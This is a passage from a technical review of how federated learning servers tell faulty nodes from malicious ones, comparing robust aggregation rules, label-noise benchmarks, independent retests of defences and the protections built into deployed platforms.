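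Without a defence, the artifacts lowered accuracy by 50% to 60%, while the added noise lowered it by only 20% to 30%. The broken nodes did more harm than one kind of attacker, so the amount of damage is a poor guide to motive. ASMR doesn't try to infer motive and calls all these nodes "malfunctioning".

All ten nodes had equal random shares of the same images, and Konstantin and colleagues say that tests with heterogeneous data should follow. They also assume that bad nodes act independently and so don't resemble one another. Several hospitals with the same badly calibrated scanner would break that assumption without malice.

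### FNBench: wrong labels in 18 methods

Researchers have probably simulated wrong labels more than any other data fault. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 methods on five image datasets and one of news texts, with 100 nodes. The researchers flipped some labels at random, took other wrong labels from paid online annotators who had mislabelled about 40% of the CIFAR images, and took the rest from a million clothing pictures labelled using text from shopping websites.

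In the tests with flipped labels, the error rate rose steadily from zero at the first node to 40% or 80% at the last, so there was no natural boundary between good and bad nodes, although most detectors look for one. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for CIFAR-10 in per cent. "One-way errors" means that annotators mistake each class for one particular other class. FedELC is a method designed to handle wrong labels.

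| Rule | Random errors, uneven data | One-way errors, uneven data | Human errors, similar data | Human errors, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 60.1 | 54.3 | 88.4 | 64.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 49.2 | 42.0 | 85.8 | 47.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 56.4 | 38.2 | 85.9 | 33.2 |
| Geometric median | 60.6 | 54.3 | 88.2 | 62.9 |
| Krum | 20.3 | 13.8 | 75.6 | 15.1 |
| FedELC | 59.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 78.1 |

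The geometric median did about as well as the plain mean, and the other robust rules did worse in every column. Krum did worst because it uses a single node's model, and when the data is uneven, that model has been trained on only some of the classes. This lowered its score by 49 points in the last column.

*Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (2024) presents FedELC, which sorts nodes into a cleaner and a noisier group, then corrects the labels in the noisier group and keeps those nodes in the training. FedELC did much better than any robust rule in two of the four columns. But Jiang also worked on FedELC, and the comparison mostly used each method's published settings instead of retuning them. On the 100-class version with human errors and similar data, the plain mean beat FedELC by 57.2 to 55.9.

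FNBench measures the accuracy of the final model, not how many noisy nodes each method identified. It also includes no deliberate attacks, so it can't show whether a method distinguishes them from label errors. It does show that leaving out imperfect nodes can do more harm than their errors do.

### Three treatments for each node

Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, present FedCRF, in which the server considers three treatments for each node: full weight ($y=1$), a quarter of the weight ($y=0.25$) and exclusion ($y=0$). It starts with a reliability score between 0 and 1:

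$$\rho_k=\sigma\left(2c_k-d_k-\tfrac12 h_k\right)$$

Here $c_k$ is the cosine similarity between the node's update and the coordinate-wise median, $d_k$ is the update's distance from that median divided by the typical distance, and $h_k$ measures how unusually long the update is. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

Each treatment then gets a starting probability $\pi_k(y)$ proportional to $\rho_k^{\,y}(1-\rho_k)^{1-y}$. A score of 0.9 gives an average treatment of 0.80, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.15. The server adjusts these probabilities with an energy function, which is lower for more plausible combinations of treatments:

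$$E=-\sum_k\log\pi_k(y_k)+\lambda\sum_{j<k}A_{jk}\,(y_j-y_k)^2$$

The second sum penalizes treating similar nodes differently. The similarity $A_{jk}$ is high only if both nodes also have good scores, which limits how much attackers can support one another. After five rounds of adjustment, the server multiplies each node's usual weight by its average treatment. A second version scores nodes by how much their models improve on ten examples per class that the server holds, and a third combines both kinds of evidence.

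The main fault test added strong random noise to the training images of 30% of the nodes. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, the FEMNIST handwriting set, and photographs of skin lesions from six medical centres.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | FEMNIST, clean | FEMNIST, noisy | Skin, clean | Skin, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 84.5 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 53.3 |
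| FedCRF, updates only | 84.6 | 80.8 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| FedCRF, server's examples | 84.3 | 82.7 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 54.4 |
| FedCRF, both | 84.7 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 69.1 | 55.5 |

FedCRF helped on CIFAR-10 and the skin images, but on FEMNIST the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. When 20% of the nodes were malicious, the version that used the server's examples kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 83% or more under five attacks, and the two trigger-based backdoors succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. On FEMNIST, those backdoors succeeded more than 99% of the time under every version.

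For wrong labels, Kirilenko and colleagues report only how the average treatment changed during training on CIFAR-10. With only the updates as input, this average was near zero from the first round for nodes that reversed their updates or sent enlarged backdoors. It fell to near zero by round 8 for nodes with 80% wrong labels and by round 15 for nodes with 50% wrong labels. For nodes with noisy images it settled at 0.15 to 0.2, compared with about 0.3 for clean nodes.

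Attackers can fall slowly too, so speed does not reliably distinguish them from broken nodes. Nodes using the stealthier A Little Is Enough attack took about seven rounds to reach zero, even when the server used its own examples. The speed probably reflects how far an update lies from the others, whatever the reason. FedCRF's three labels likewise describe how to treat a node, not what is wrong with it.

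### FedDebug: comparing activity inside the models

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *FedDebug*, look inside the nodes' models. They assume that training on wrong labels changes which of a network's units, or neurons, respond to an image. A developer who notices unusually high losses can start the following search:

1. The server generates random images, which need no labels, and selects ten on which at least five models agree about the class, with a different group agreeing each time.
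2. For each image, it records which neurons in each model are active, meaning that their output exceeds a small threshold.
3. It leaves out one node at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models.
4. It names the node whose omission gives the highest count.

Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 are active in models A, B and C, but only neurons 1 and 9 are active in model D. If the server removes D, the remaining models share three active neurons. If it removes A, B or C instead, the remaining models share only one, so the server flags D. This procedure always flags a node, even when all the nodes are normal.

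FedDebug correctly identified a single faulty node among 10, 30 or 50 on each of 100 images in all 36 settings. The faulty node's labels were all wrong. To find several faulty nodes, the server removes the node it has identified and repeats the search. With two to seven faulty nodes among 30 or 50, average accuracy was 90.3%, but it was only 50% to 80% for 50 nodes with ResNet-50, a common image network.

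Gill and colleagues define accuracy as the share of test images on which the search identifies the correct nodes. They can't have calculated all the results for several faulty nodes this way, because a share of ten images can't be a value such as 57.1%. This value is 4/7, so the figures are evidently the average share of faulty nodes found.

FedDebug is less accurate when faults are milder. When 40% of one node's labels were wrong, FedDebug's accuracy was about 88% with ResNet and 58% with DenseNet. Milder faults also do less harm to the shared model. When one node in ten had 60% of its labels wrong, the shared model's accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.1%.

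Gill and colleagues list labelling mistakes, measurement errors and data poisoning among the causes of a faulty model. FedDebug finds the faulty node, but the developer has to work out the cause.

### Signs that might separate fault from malice

None of these four studies classifies causes, but their experiments and some related ones show what an investigator might look for.

A sudden change may suggest an attack, but it can also come from a software bug. In Bhaskar and colleagues' simulation, every node's loss developed steadily until the malicious node began to manipulate its reports, and then its deviation jumped. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) simulated a keyboard app with a bug that joined the first two words of some sentences, so that "i have" became a single unknown word. A modeller would see a spike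 in unknown words although every phone was honest. An attack may also show no sudden change. Kirilenko and colleagues' attackers were malicious from the first round, so there was no earlier honest behaviour to compare theirs with. Persistence doesn't distinguish hardware faults from attacks either, since both can come and go.

FoolsGold treats coordination between nodes as a sign of malice, and its tests with groups of fake nodes support this. The keyboard bug is a counterexample here too, because thousands of phones could make the same mistake. The server can look for an innocent link between the nodes, such as a shared app version or scanner model. Looking for coordination doesn't help to identify a lone attacker.

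Damage confined to one class can come from a targeted attack, such as one tested by Kirilenko and colleagues in which malicious nodes relabelled all examples of one class as another. But the one-way errors in *FNBench* look much the same, and an annotator who can't tell two similar classes apart would produce them honestly. A trigger unrelated to the task is stronger evidence of an attack. In Kirilenko and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, backdoors under median aggregation succeeded more than 90% of the time while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 85%, a combination that random labelling errors would be unlikely to produce. Even so, a hospital that stamps a mark on the X-rays of its sickest patients could create a trigger by accident. Testing for a trigger also requires knowing what it is.

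In *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino (2024) simulated ten nodes, two of which added random numbers to the first layer of their models, and based the anomaly score on each node's own loss. A server with some examples of its own could measure the loss of such a model and compare it with the value the node reported. If the measured loss is high, a node that also reported a high loss is more likely to be broken, while one that reported a normal loss may be lying.

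An honest node can also fail this test. *FedRG* (2026) points out that large networks eventually memorise wrong labels, so their loss on those labels falls. A node with bad labels can therefore truthfully report a low loss for a model that does badly on the server's examples, and so can an attacker who trains faithfully on poisoned data.

The last sign is whether a node's updates change after repair. FedDebug lets the developer go back to the round where the trouble began and retrain without the suspect node. If the model recovers, that node probably caused the damage, though not necessarily on purpose. Letting the node repair its data and return would be a better test of motive, but none of these studies tried it. An attacker could pass that test by behaving well for a while, as the on-and-off attackers in the FLDetector tests did, and an honest hospital with rare patients would fail it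 because it has no faulty data to repair.

### How many flagged nodes are honest

Suppose 10 of 1,000 nodes are malicious, and a check catches all ten but also flags 5% of the other 990, which is 49.5 nodes on average. Of the 59.5 flagged nodes, 83% are then honest, meaning they are broken or unusual but not malicious.

Excluding all of them is worthwhile only if keeping one malicious node does at least five times as much harm as losing one honest node. That may well be true for a backdoor in a medical model, but it probably isn't for a weak untargeted attack.

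A second sign can considerably change the odds that a flagged node is malicious. If all the malicious nodes show it but only a tenth of the flagged honest ones do, ten malicious and about five honest nodes remain. This helps only if the sign adds new information. Repeating the same check in the next round doesn't help with a hospital whose patients are still just as unusual.

### A graded response

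The first flag gives little information about the cause, so the server can begin with steps that are easy to undo. The table compares how each step affects the three kinds of node.

| Step | Honest node with rare data | Broken node | Malicious node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce its weight | The model learns less from it | Its errors do less damage | It can send a longer update unless the server clips |
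| Hold it out for some rounds | The model learns nothing from it meanwhile | Its errors stop, and its owner has time to fix them | The attack stops but can resume |
| Ask it to check its data | Its staff lose time | Its owner may find the fault and save the data | It learns of the suspicion and can lie |
| Block it | The model loses its data for good | The model loses data that its owner could have repaired | The attack ends unless it returns under a new name |

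Down-weighting is suitable when there is only weak evidence that a node is faulty or malicious. In the earlier example of nine nodes that favour 0 and one that favours 10, cutting the outlier's weight to a tenth of its original value lowers the mean from 1 to 0.11. This removes most of the damage if the node is malicious, but also most of its legitimate influence if it is honest. Some faults need no response, such as the noisy inputs that hardly affected accuracy in the tests of Adaptive Federated Averaging.

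Excluding a node does less harm to the model when other nodes have similar data. In the ASMR tests, every node had a random share of the same images, so the server could exclude three of them with little harm. Krum's results in FNBench show that exclusion does much more harm when each node holds only a few classes. Exclusion is still safer than down-weighting when there are signs of a backdoor, which may need only a small weight to work. Phones may take part only once, so a temporary exclusion can turn out to be permanent.

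Asking a node's owner to check its data is practical when the nodes are hospitals or banks with staff who can inspect labels, equipment and recent software changes. Software can also correct some labels. *FedSIR* (2026) identifies nodes with clean labels, uses what their models have learned about each class to relabel the examples on noisy nodes, and then includes all the nodes in the average. Automatic correction can damage good data, since a detector that relies on high losses may mistake difficult but correctly labelled examples for errors. Rare cases are often difficult, so the owner should review corrections to them.

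The operator can look for a fault common to many phones without seeing real examples or asking users to inspect their data. Augenstein and colleagues trained a text generator across the nodes, adding noise to protect individual users. When they set the bug rate to 10%, "i have" and "i am" became the most common unknown words it generated, ahead of ordinary jargon such as "regex". *GS-WGAN* (2020) applies the idea to images, training one generator on suspect devices and another on devices that seem normal. The first generator's images clearly showed inverted pixels, although only some of the suspect devices had the bug. These methods reveal faults that many devices share, but they are unlikely to explain one unusual phone.

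Blocking an honest node is the most harmful mistake, so the server should need stronger evidence than an unusual update, such as proof that the node lied about its data or resumed an attack after a claimed repair. By default, FedDebug bars a node from further training once the developer has identified it as faulty, but the developer can readmit it. Thakur and colleagues remove flagged nodes from all later rounds and suggest the mean or median anomaly score as the threshold. If the server recalculated the median for the remaining nodes in each round, it would reduce ten honest nodes with different scores to five, then three, then two.

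## Retests: how the checks fare under harder conditions

Most of the results so far come from the designers of the checks, who also chose the data, the attacks and the measures of success. *Decoding FL Defenses*, by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, reviews 50 papers on defences and criticises six common choices in how the defences were tested.

| Choice | Share of papers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
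| Relying on MNIST, the handwritten digits | about 30% | Many attacks hardly lower accuracy on such an easy task, so a useless check can seem to work |
| Giving all nodes identically distributed data | about 50% | Honest updates lie close together, so bad ones stand out |
| Having nodes send a single gradient per round | about 40% | Training takes many more rounds, so an attack does more damage and a defence seems more useful |
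| Testing only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% | A real attacker may try harder to avoid detection |
| Leaving out cross-device federations (24% covered them) | 76% | The server has a complete record of every node, which it wouldn't have with phones |
| Reporting only overall accuracy (4% gave results per node) | 96% | A good average can hide nodes for which the model fails |

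These shares don't prove that any particular check fails, so Khan and colleagues retested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack. In most of their tests, 20% of the nodes were malicious.

### The trimmed mean on harder data

When nodes trained for several steps per round, the trim attack, which targets the trimmed mean, lowered accuracy by at most 2% on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. A researcher who tested only on MNIST with this kind of training would have concluded that the trimmed mean stops the attack.

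The way researchers split the data also matters. A Dirichlet split draws a separate random mix of classes for each node, unlike the grouped split in the FLTrust tests. Lowering its parameter $\alpha$ makes the mixes more uneven. The table shows the trimmed mean's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, in per cent.

| Split | No attack | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped, nearly uniform | 89 | 84 |
| Grouped, very uneven | 84 | 75 |
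| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$ | 88 | 80 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.1$ | 86 | 59 |

Without an attack, the model is slightly more accurate on the most uneven Dirichlet split than on the most uneven grouped split, but under attack it is 16 points less accurate. Accuracy without an attack is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a federation is. A stronger attack that adapts to the data in every round lowered accuracy on the Dirichlet split to 51%.

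Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates lie further apart when each node has its own mix of data, which makes a malicious update harder to distinguish. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports tests with 25 nodes, 6 or 12 of which carried out a mixture of six attacks. In these tests too, every rule lost accuracy as the data became more uneven.

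Faster training reduces the damage from attacks. On MNIST, the trim attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% when nodes sent single gradients for 2,000 rounds. When nodes trained for several steps per round, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds and the attack lowered that only to 96%, probably because the attacker had less time. This leaves less damage for a repair method to undo. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy with a fifth of the usual node updates, while retraining from scratch with the same number of updates reached about 80%.

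Overall accuracy can also make an attack look milder than it is. Khan and colleagues kept all the CIFAR-10 training images of one class and a tenth of the images of the other nine. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, compared with 43% on balanced data, so the attack seemed less harmful. But the average accuracy per class was only 27%, because the model still did fairly well on the common class and badly on the rest.

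### FLDetector on FEMNIST

FLDetector predicts each node's update from its previous one, and in its designers' tests it missed no malicious node on FEMNIST. When Khan and colleagues made small changes to the images or labels, FLDetector still made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but on FEMNIST it missed every malicious node and flagged no honest ones.

They blame the differences between people's handwriting, which spread out the honest updates. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original tests used the same naturally uneven data. FLDetector removes nodes only if their suspicion scores form separate groups, so it probably never found two groups. The altered data, the smaller share of malicious nodes (20% instead of 28%) or a difference in the code could have caused this. Dou and colleagues, who also tested on FEMNIST, got mixed results with FLDetector.

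### Nodes that take part only now and then

To test a large federation, Khan and colleagues used posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. The server sampled 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, for a total of 75,000 selections. If every user was equally likely to be chosen, about 80% never took part and only about 2% took part more than once.

FLDetector needs a node's update from the previous round, but in this cross-device setting the chance that a sampled user also took part in that round is about 0.015%. Adaptive Federated Averaging can't block a node until it has failed the filter about six times, which would practically never happen in this setting. Even if a user does return, the shared model may have changed so much that their old update is a poor basis for a prediction. Khan and colleagues therefore judged FLDetector and FedRecover incompatible with cross-device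 federations and didn't run them there. Storage is another obstacle for FedRecover, whose record of all past updates took up about 200 GB after 1,000 rounds on MNIST.

Scale also makes attacks harder. Controlling 20% of the Stack Overflow users would require taking over more than 60,000 devices. With 20% malicious users, the attack badly damaged even a large federation that used the plain mean, but with fewer than 2% it had no effect. This threshold depends on the task, since attacks in earlier tests on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and shopping data had some effect with only 0.01% malicious nodes.

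### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. They ran each pairing on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with data that was either similar or uneven across nodes, and with two training algorithms, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every node took part in every round. When nodes sent single gradients, 24 of 50 were malicious, and when they trained for several passes per round, 4 of 20 were.

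The table gives averages over all these settings for some of the defences. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those that lie farthest out along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds random noise to the result.

| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
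| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

Of the 17 defences, only FLTrust, DnC and FLAME beat the plain mean by more than ten points in every column. FLTrust was the most accurate under untargeted attacks, but its server had data from the same distribution as the nodes' data. Multi-Krum was the best defence against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but under untargeted attacks on MNIST it did worse than no defence. FoolsGold didn't run on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't carry over to the new task.

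The high share of malicious nodes explains some of the failures. With 24 malicious nodes, Krum's guarantee requires at least 51 nodes in total, but there were only 50. Bucketing did worse than the plain mean on both datasets under untargeted attacks, with average accuracies of 38.5% and 41.1%. Even if the server groups the nodes in pairs, about 73% of the pairs contain at least one malicious node. As the malicious share on MNIST rose from 10% to 48%, Krum lost about 35% of its accuracy and FLAME about 20%, but FLTrust and DnC lost only about 1%.

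Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks do more harm when nodes send single gradients. Khan and colleagues found the same. In the benchmark, however, the share of malicious nodes also fell from 48% to 20% between the two algorithms, which could explain much of the difference.

The defences again did worse on uneven data. Under untargeted attacks, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80% on such data, and the next best defence averaged about 66%.

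### Strongly uneven data

In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested nine rules on a more uneven split of CIFAR-10 ($\alpha=0.1$). The server sampled 10 of 100 nodes per round, two of them malicious. Their own rule, SpectralKrum, uses the last 50 combined updates to estimate the directions in which the model usually moves. It applies Krum to the part of each update that lies in those directions and rejects updates whose remaining part is too large. It needs no record of individual nodes, so it can work when nodes rarely return.

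The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all training rounds, so the finished models were more accurate than these figures. The last column is for an attack designed to evade checks like SpectralKrum.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed updates | Updates within the honest spread | Attack on SpectralKrum-type checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
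| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

The choice of aggregation rule affected accuracy more than most of the attacks did. Even without an attack, Krum's accuracy was 31 points below the geometric median's. Multi-Krum was also less accurate than the geometric median without an attack, but lost less than one point under any attack in the table. The comparison doesn't include the plain mean, so it can't show how much accuracy the robust rules lose when all nodes are honest.

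SpectralKrum did better under these attacks than with no attack, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. Its published settings are also inconsistent. They specify 50 directions, but the server discards a fifth of the 50 stored updates, and the remaining 40 can define at most 40 directions. According to the paper, the server should then fall back on the coordinate-wise median. SpectralKrum's results differ from the median's, so the tested version must have worked differently.

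### Lost data or attack damage

A retest can also make a check look worse than it is. When a hospital turns malicious, the model is attacked and also loses that hospital's honest data, which even a perfect filter can't restore. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, separated the two effects by training each model a third time without that hospital. The tests used real records from federations of four to six hospitals or regions.

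In the largest test, six centres trained a model to classify skin lesions, and one centre held 53.4% of the images. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when that centre turned malicious, averaged over several attacks.

| Rule | Lost with the centre's honest data | Lost to the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, equal weights | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median, equal weights | 7.5 | 3.8 |
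| Geometric median, equal weights | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Median, weighted by number of examples | 11.4 | 25.1 |

With equal weights, the robust rules had stopped most of the attack, although a simple before-and-after comparison would show a drop of about 11 to 13 points. The weighted median failed because one centre had more than half the total weight, so the median was always that centre's update. Even when every centre was honest, accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% with the weighted median, compared with 74.3% with the weighted mean.

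Krum again did badly without an attack. On the skin images it reached 23.2%, compared with 49.6% for the unweighted mean, while centred clipping lost almost nothing.

### Attackers who know the check

An attacker who knows how a check works can keep their updates within the range it accepts. Khan and colleagues tested such an attack on FLDetector with 5% to 20% malicious nodes, four datasets and two training algorithms. FLDetector missed at least some malicious nodes in 30 of the 32 combinations, and missed every malicious node in 20 of those. The table shows error rates, in per cent, when 20% of nodes were malicious.

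| Dataset | Single gradients: good nodes flagged | Single gradients: bad nodes missed | Several steps: good nodes flagged | Several steps: bad nodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62 | 30 | 6 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 33 | 17 | 67 |
| FEMNIST | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The FEMNIST row is not evidence that this attack is strong, because FLDetector missed every malicious node there even without it. On MNIST, however, the check became worse than no check. With single gradients, the server would remove 36 of the 80 honest nodes and none of the 20 malicious ones, which would raise the malicious share from 20% to 31%.

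Khan and colleagues don't report how accurate the models were after attackers evaded FLDetector, but they do report how detection errors affected FedRecover, which depends on a detector to exclude malicious nodes. On FEMNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%, and FedRecover raised it to 74%. When the detector missed 30% of the malicious nodes and flagged 30% of the benign ones, FedRecover reached only 67%, one percentage point above the accuracy after the attack.

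Attackers don't always gain this much from knowing the check. With balanced root data, for example, FLTrust lost little accuracy under Cao and colleagues' adaptive attack. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust rules, makes such tests easier to run because it includes attacks that adjust their strength automatically.

### Whether hidden updates do less harm

Defenders can reply that an attacker who stays within the spread of honest updates can't do much damage. If 20 of 100 nodes each send a value one standard deviation from the honest mean, the plain mean moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. In the FLDetector experiments, the backdoor rarely worked when the attacker stayed close to the predicted updates, which partly supports this argument. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suggest that trying too hard to avoid detection may weaken an attack.

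Their benchmark includes attacks that limit how far malicious updates stray from honest ones (A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum) and attacks with no such limit (random noise and reversed updates). The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the defences, when nodes sent single gradients.

| Data | No attack | Random noise | Reversed updates | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
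|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar | 96.9 | 58.0 | 51.5 | 88.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| MNIST, uneven | 93.7 | 66.2 | 42.3 | 31.6 | 27.6 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 74.7 | 52.1 | 57.8 | 74.4 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 63.0 | 42.8 | 44.9 | 57.7 | 49.9 | 50.6 |

The hidden attacks did less damage than the crude ones in three of the four rows. They did by far the most damage on uneven MNIST data, where honest nodes' updates vary more. The 48% share of malicious nodes doesn't fully explain this, because Min-Sum also lowered accuracy there to 24.5% with 20% malicious nodes and several training passes.

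Attacks can also succeed when nodes hold similar data. In that setting, with several training passes per round, the A Little Is Enough attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 98.5% to 53.1%. Its weak effect on CIFAR-10 may be misleading, because Zhang, Liu and colleagues think its strength was set too low there. The MNIST results also qualify Khan and colleagues' view that MNIST is inherently robust, which they based mainly on the trim attack.

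In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, by contrast, no rule lost more than 3.4 points to updates within the honest spread, even on strongly uneven data. But this is an average over all nodes, and a single node can lose much more. In Malkani's federation of four hospitals that predicted heart disease, an attack within the honest spread did the least damage of any attack on average. Yet the worst-served honest hospital lost 8.6 points under the geometric median and 9.5 under the coordinate-wise median, compared with 0.3 under the plain mean.

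The median can react more strongly than the mean because it depends on the order of the values. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0, 4 and 10, and a malicious one sends 1, which is within their range. The mean falls from 4.67 to 3.75, but the median falls from 4 to 2.5.

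## Deployed systems: what operators can see and what they use

The retests were simulations too. In a working federation, the operator can use only the rules the software supports and check only what the server sees.

### Rules built into the platforms

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from academia. All 14 offer federated averaging, but only three list a robust aggregation rule. IBM FL has Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the research platform Flower have Krum and Bulyan.

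The table below compares five platforms using their own documentation: TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning*, Flower's *strategy* page, OpenFL's *Override Aggregation Function*, the FEDn guide, and NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.aggregators package* for FLARE. Two of the entries are incomplete, and the comparison leaves out several platforms.

| Platform | Robust rules according to Chen and colleagues | Protection in its own documentation |
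|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Federated | None | Zeroing and clipping |
| Flower | Krum, Bulyan | Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, median, trimmed mean |
| NVIDIA FLARE | Not covered | Weights set by hand, custom rules |
| OpenFL | Not covered | Median, geometric median, custom rules |
| FEDn | Not covered | None among its built-in rules |

TensorFlow recommends zeroing as a protection against corrupted data on faulty nodes. If an update's largest entry in absolute value exceeds a threshold, the whole update becomes a vector of zeros. The threshold is $2Q+1$, where $Q$ is a running estimate of the 98th percentile of the nodes' largest entries. This suits large federations with rare faults. In the five-node example, the bad node is 20% of the federation, so if it sends (-10, -10) in every round, $Q$ settles near 10 and the threshold near 21, and the update passes.

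NVIDIA FLARE lets the operator set each node's weight by hand, so a hospital with a known fault can stay in the average at a tenth of its usual weight. Blanchard and colleagues proved that fixed weights don't stop an attacker, who can offset a low weight by sending a larger update. NVIDIA's security overview lists Byzantine-robust aggregation and reputation systems among FLARE's protections but doesn't name a specific aggregation rule. FLARE's aggregators package contains weighted means and classes that pass the updates to custom code.

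Operators may prefer a mean partly because it needs less memory. One of NVIDIA FLARE's ready-made recipes, *nvflare.app_common.np.recipes.fedavg module*, adds each update to a running sum as it arrives, whereas Krum and the median need all the updates together. For a model with a billion four-byte parameters, 100 updates take up 400 GB and a running sum 4 GB.

OpenFL's documentation includes an example of a custom rule that increases a lagging node's weight instead of reducing it. In each round, the server finds the node whose accuracy has improved least and adds 0.1 to its weight for every round in which it has come last. This may help an honest hospital with rare data, but it would also give more influence to a broken node that never improves.

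Operators don't necessarily use the robust rules that their software supports. The weighted mean is the default in OpenFL and FEDn. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues wrote in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that applications in practice used only averaging, citing systems from Google, Apple and the Chinese bank WeBank. Low accuracy may be a reason to avoid some of the alternatives. In their tests with 1,000 nodes and CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among them, the mean and clipping both reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum reached 46.9%.

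### Tests with few malicious nodes

If operators mostly use the plain mean, the risk depends on how many malicious nodes they should expect. Chen and colleagues argue that most researchers assume too many malicious nodes and assume that those nodes can take part whenever they like. When a server samples 10 of 100 nodes at random, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious nodes into a round.

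Chen and colleagues ran their own simulations with 100 nodes, of which the server sampled 10 per round. Between 1% and 10% of the nodes were malicious and tried to plant a backdoor, and the server used federated averaging without any defence. The six datasets covered photographs, handwriting, news articles, film reviews, shopping records and hospital discharge records. They averaged the backdoor's success over the last tenth of training because success in the final round alone can be due to chance.

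One study compared an ideal setting with a practical one. In the ideal setting, all nodes had equally good devices and connections, and their data were similar except for the handwriting. In the practical setting, the data were uneven, slow devices trained less, and some nodes failed to upload their updates.

Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets in the ideal setting. In the practical setting, the results varied much more:

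- On the hospital records, a backdoor that uses rare inputs still worked well at every share of malicious nodes, while three other attacks did much worse.
- On the shopping records, a distributed backdoor worked well at one share of malicious nodes, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would probably have noticed.
- On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the film reviews and the news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

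Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk. Their paper shows the results only as graphs and covers only backdoor attacks, so it doesn't establish how large the overstatement is or whether it extends to untargeted attacks.

The comparison also can't show how much random sampling protects a federation, because malicious nodes apparently went through the same random selection in both settings. Chen and colleagues calculate a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row, but this is the chance for one particular node. If ten of the 100 nodes are malicious, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds, and the chance of five such rounds in a row is about 13%.

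Uneven data seem to have weakened attacks in Chen and colleagues' study but made them more harmful in Khan and colleagues' retests. The results are compatible because Khan and colleagues tested rules that have to distinguish bad updates from honest ones, and Chen and colleagues' server didn't do this.

### The argument from large numbers

Shejwalkar and colleagues had made a similar case about untargeted attacks five years earlier. Two of the four worked at Google, which runs one of the largest federations. They pointed out that controlling 25% of the roughly one billion phones with Google's keyboard would mean controlling 250 million devices. They estimated that a phone an attacker could modify would cost about $25, so even 0.01% of the phones would cost $2.5 million. An attacker with that much money and skill could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware.

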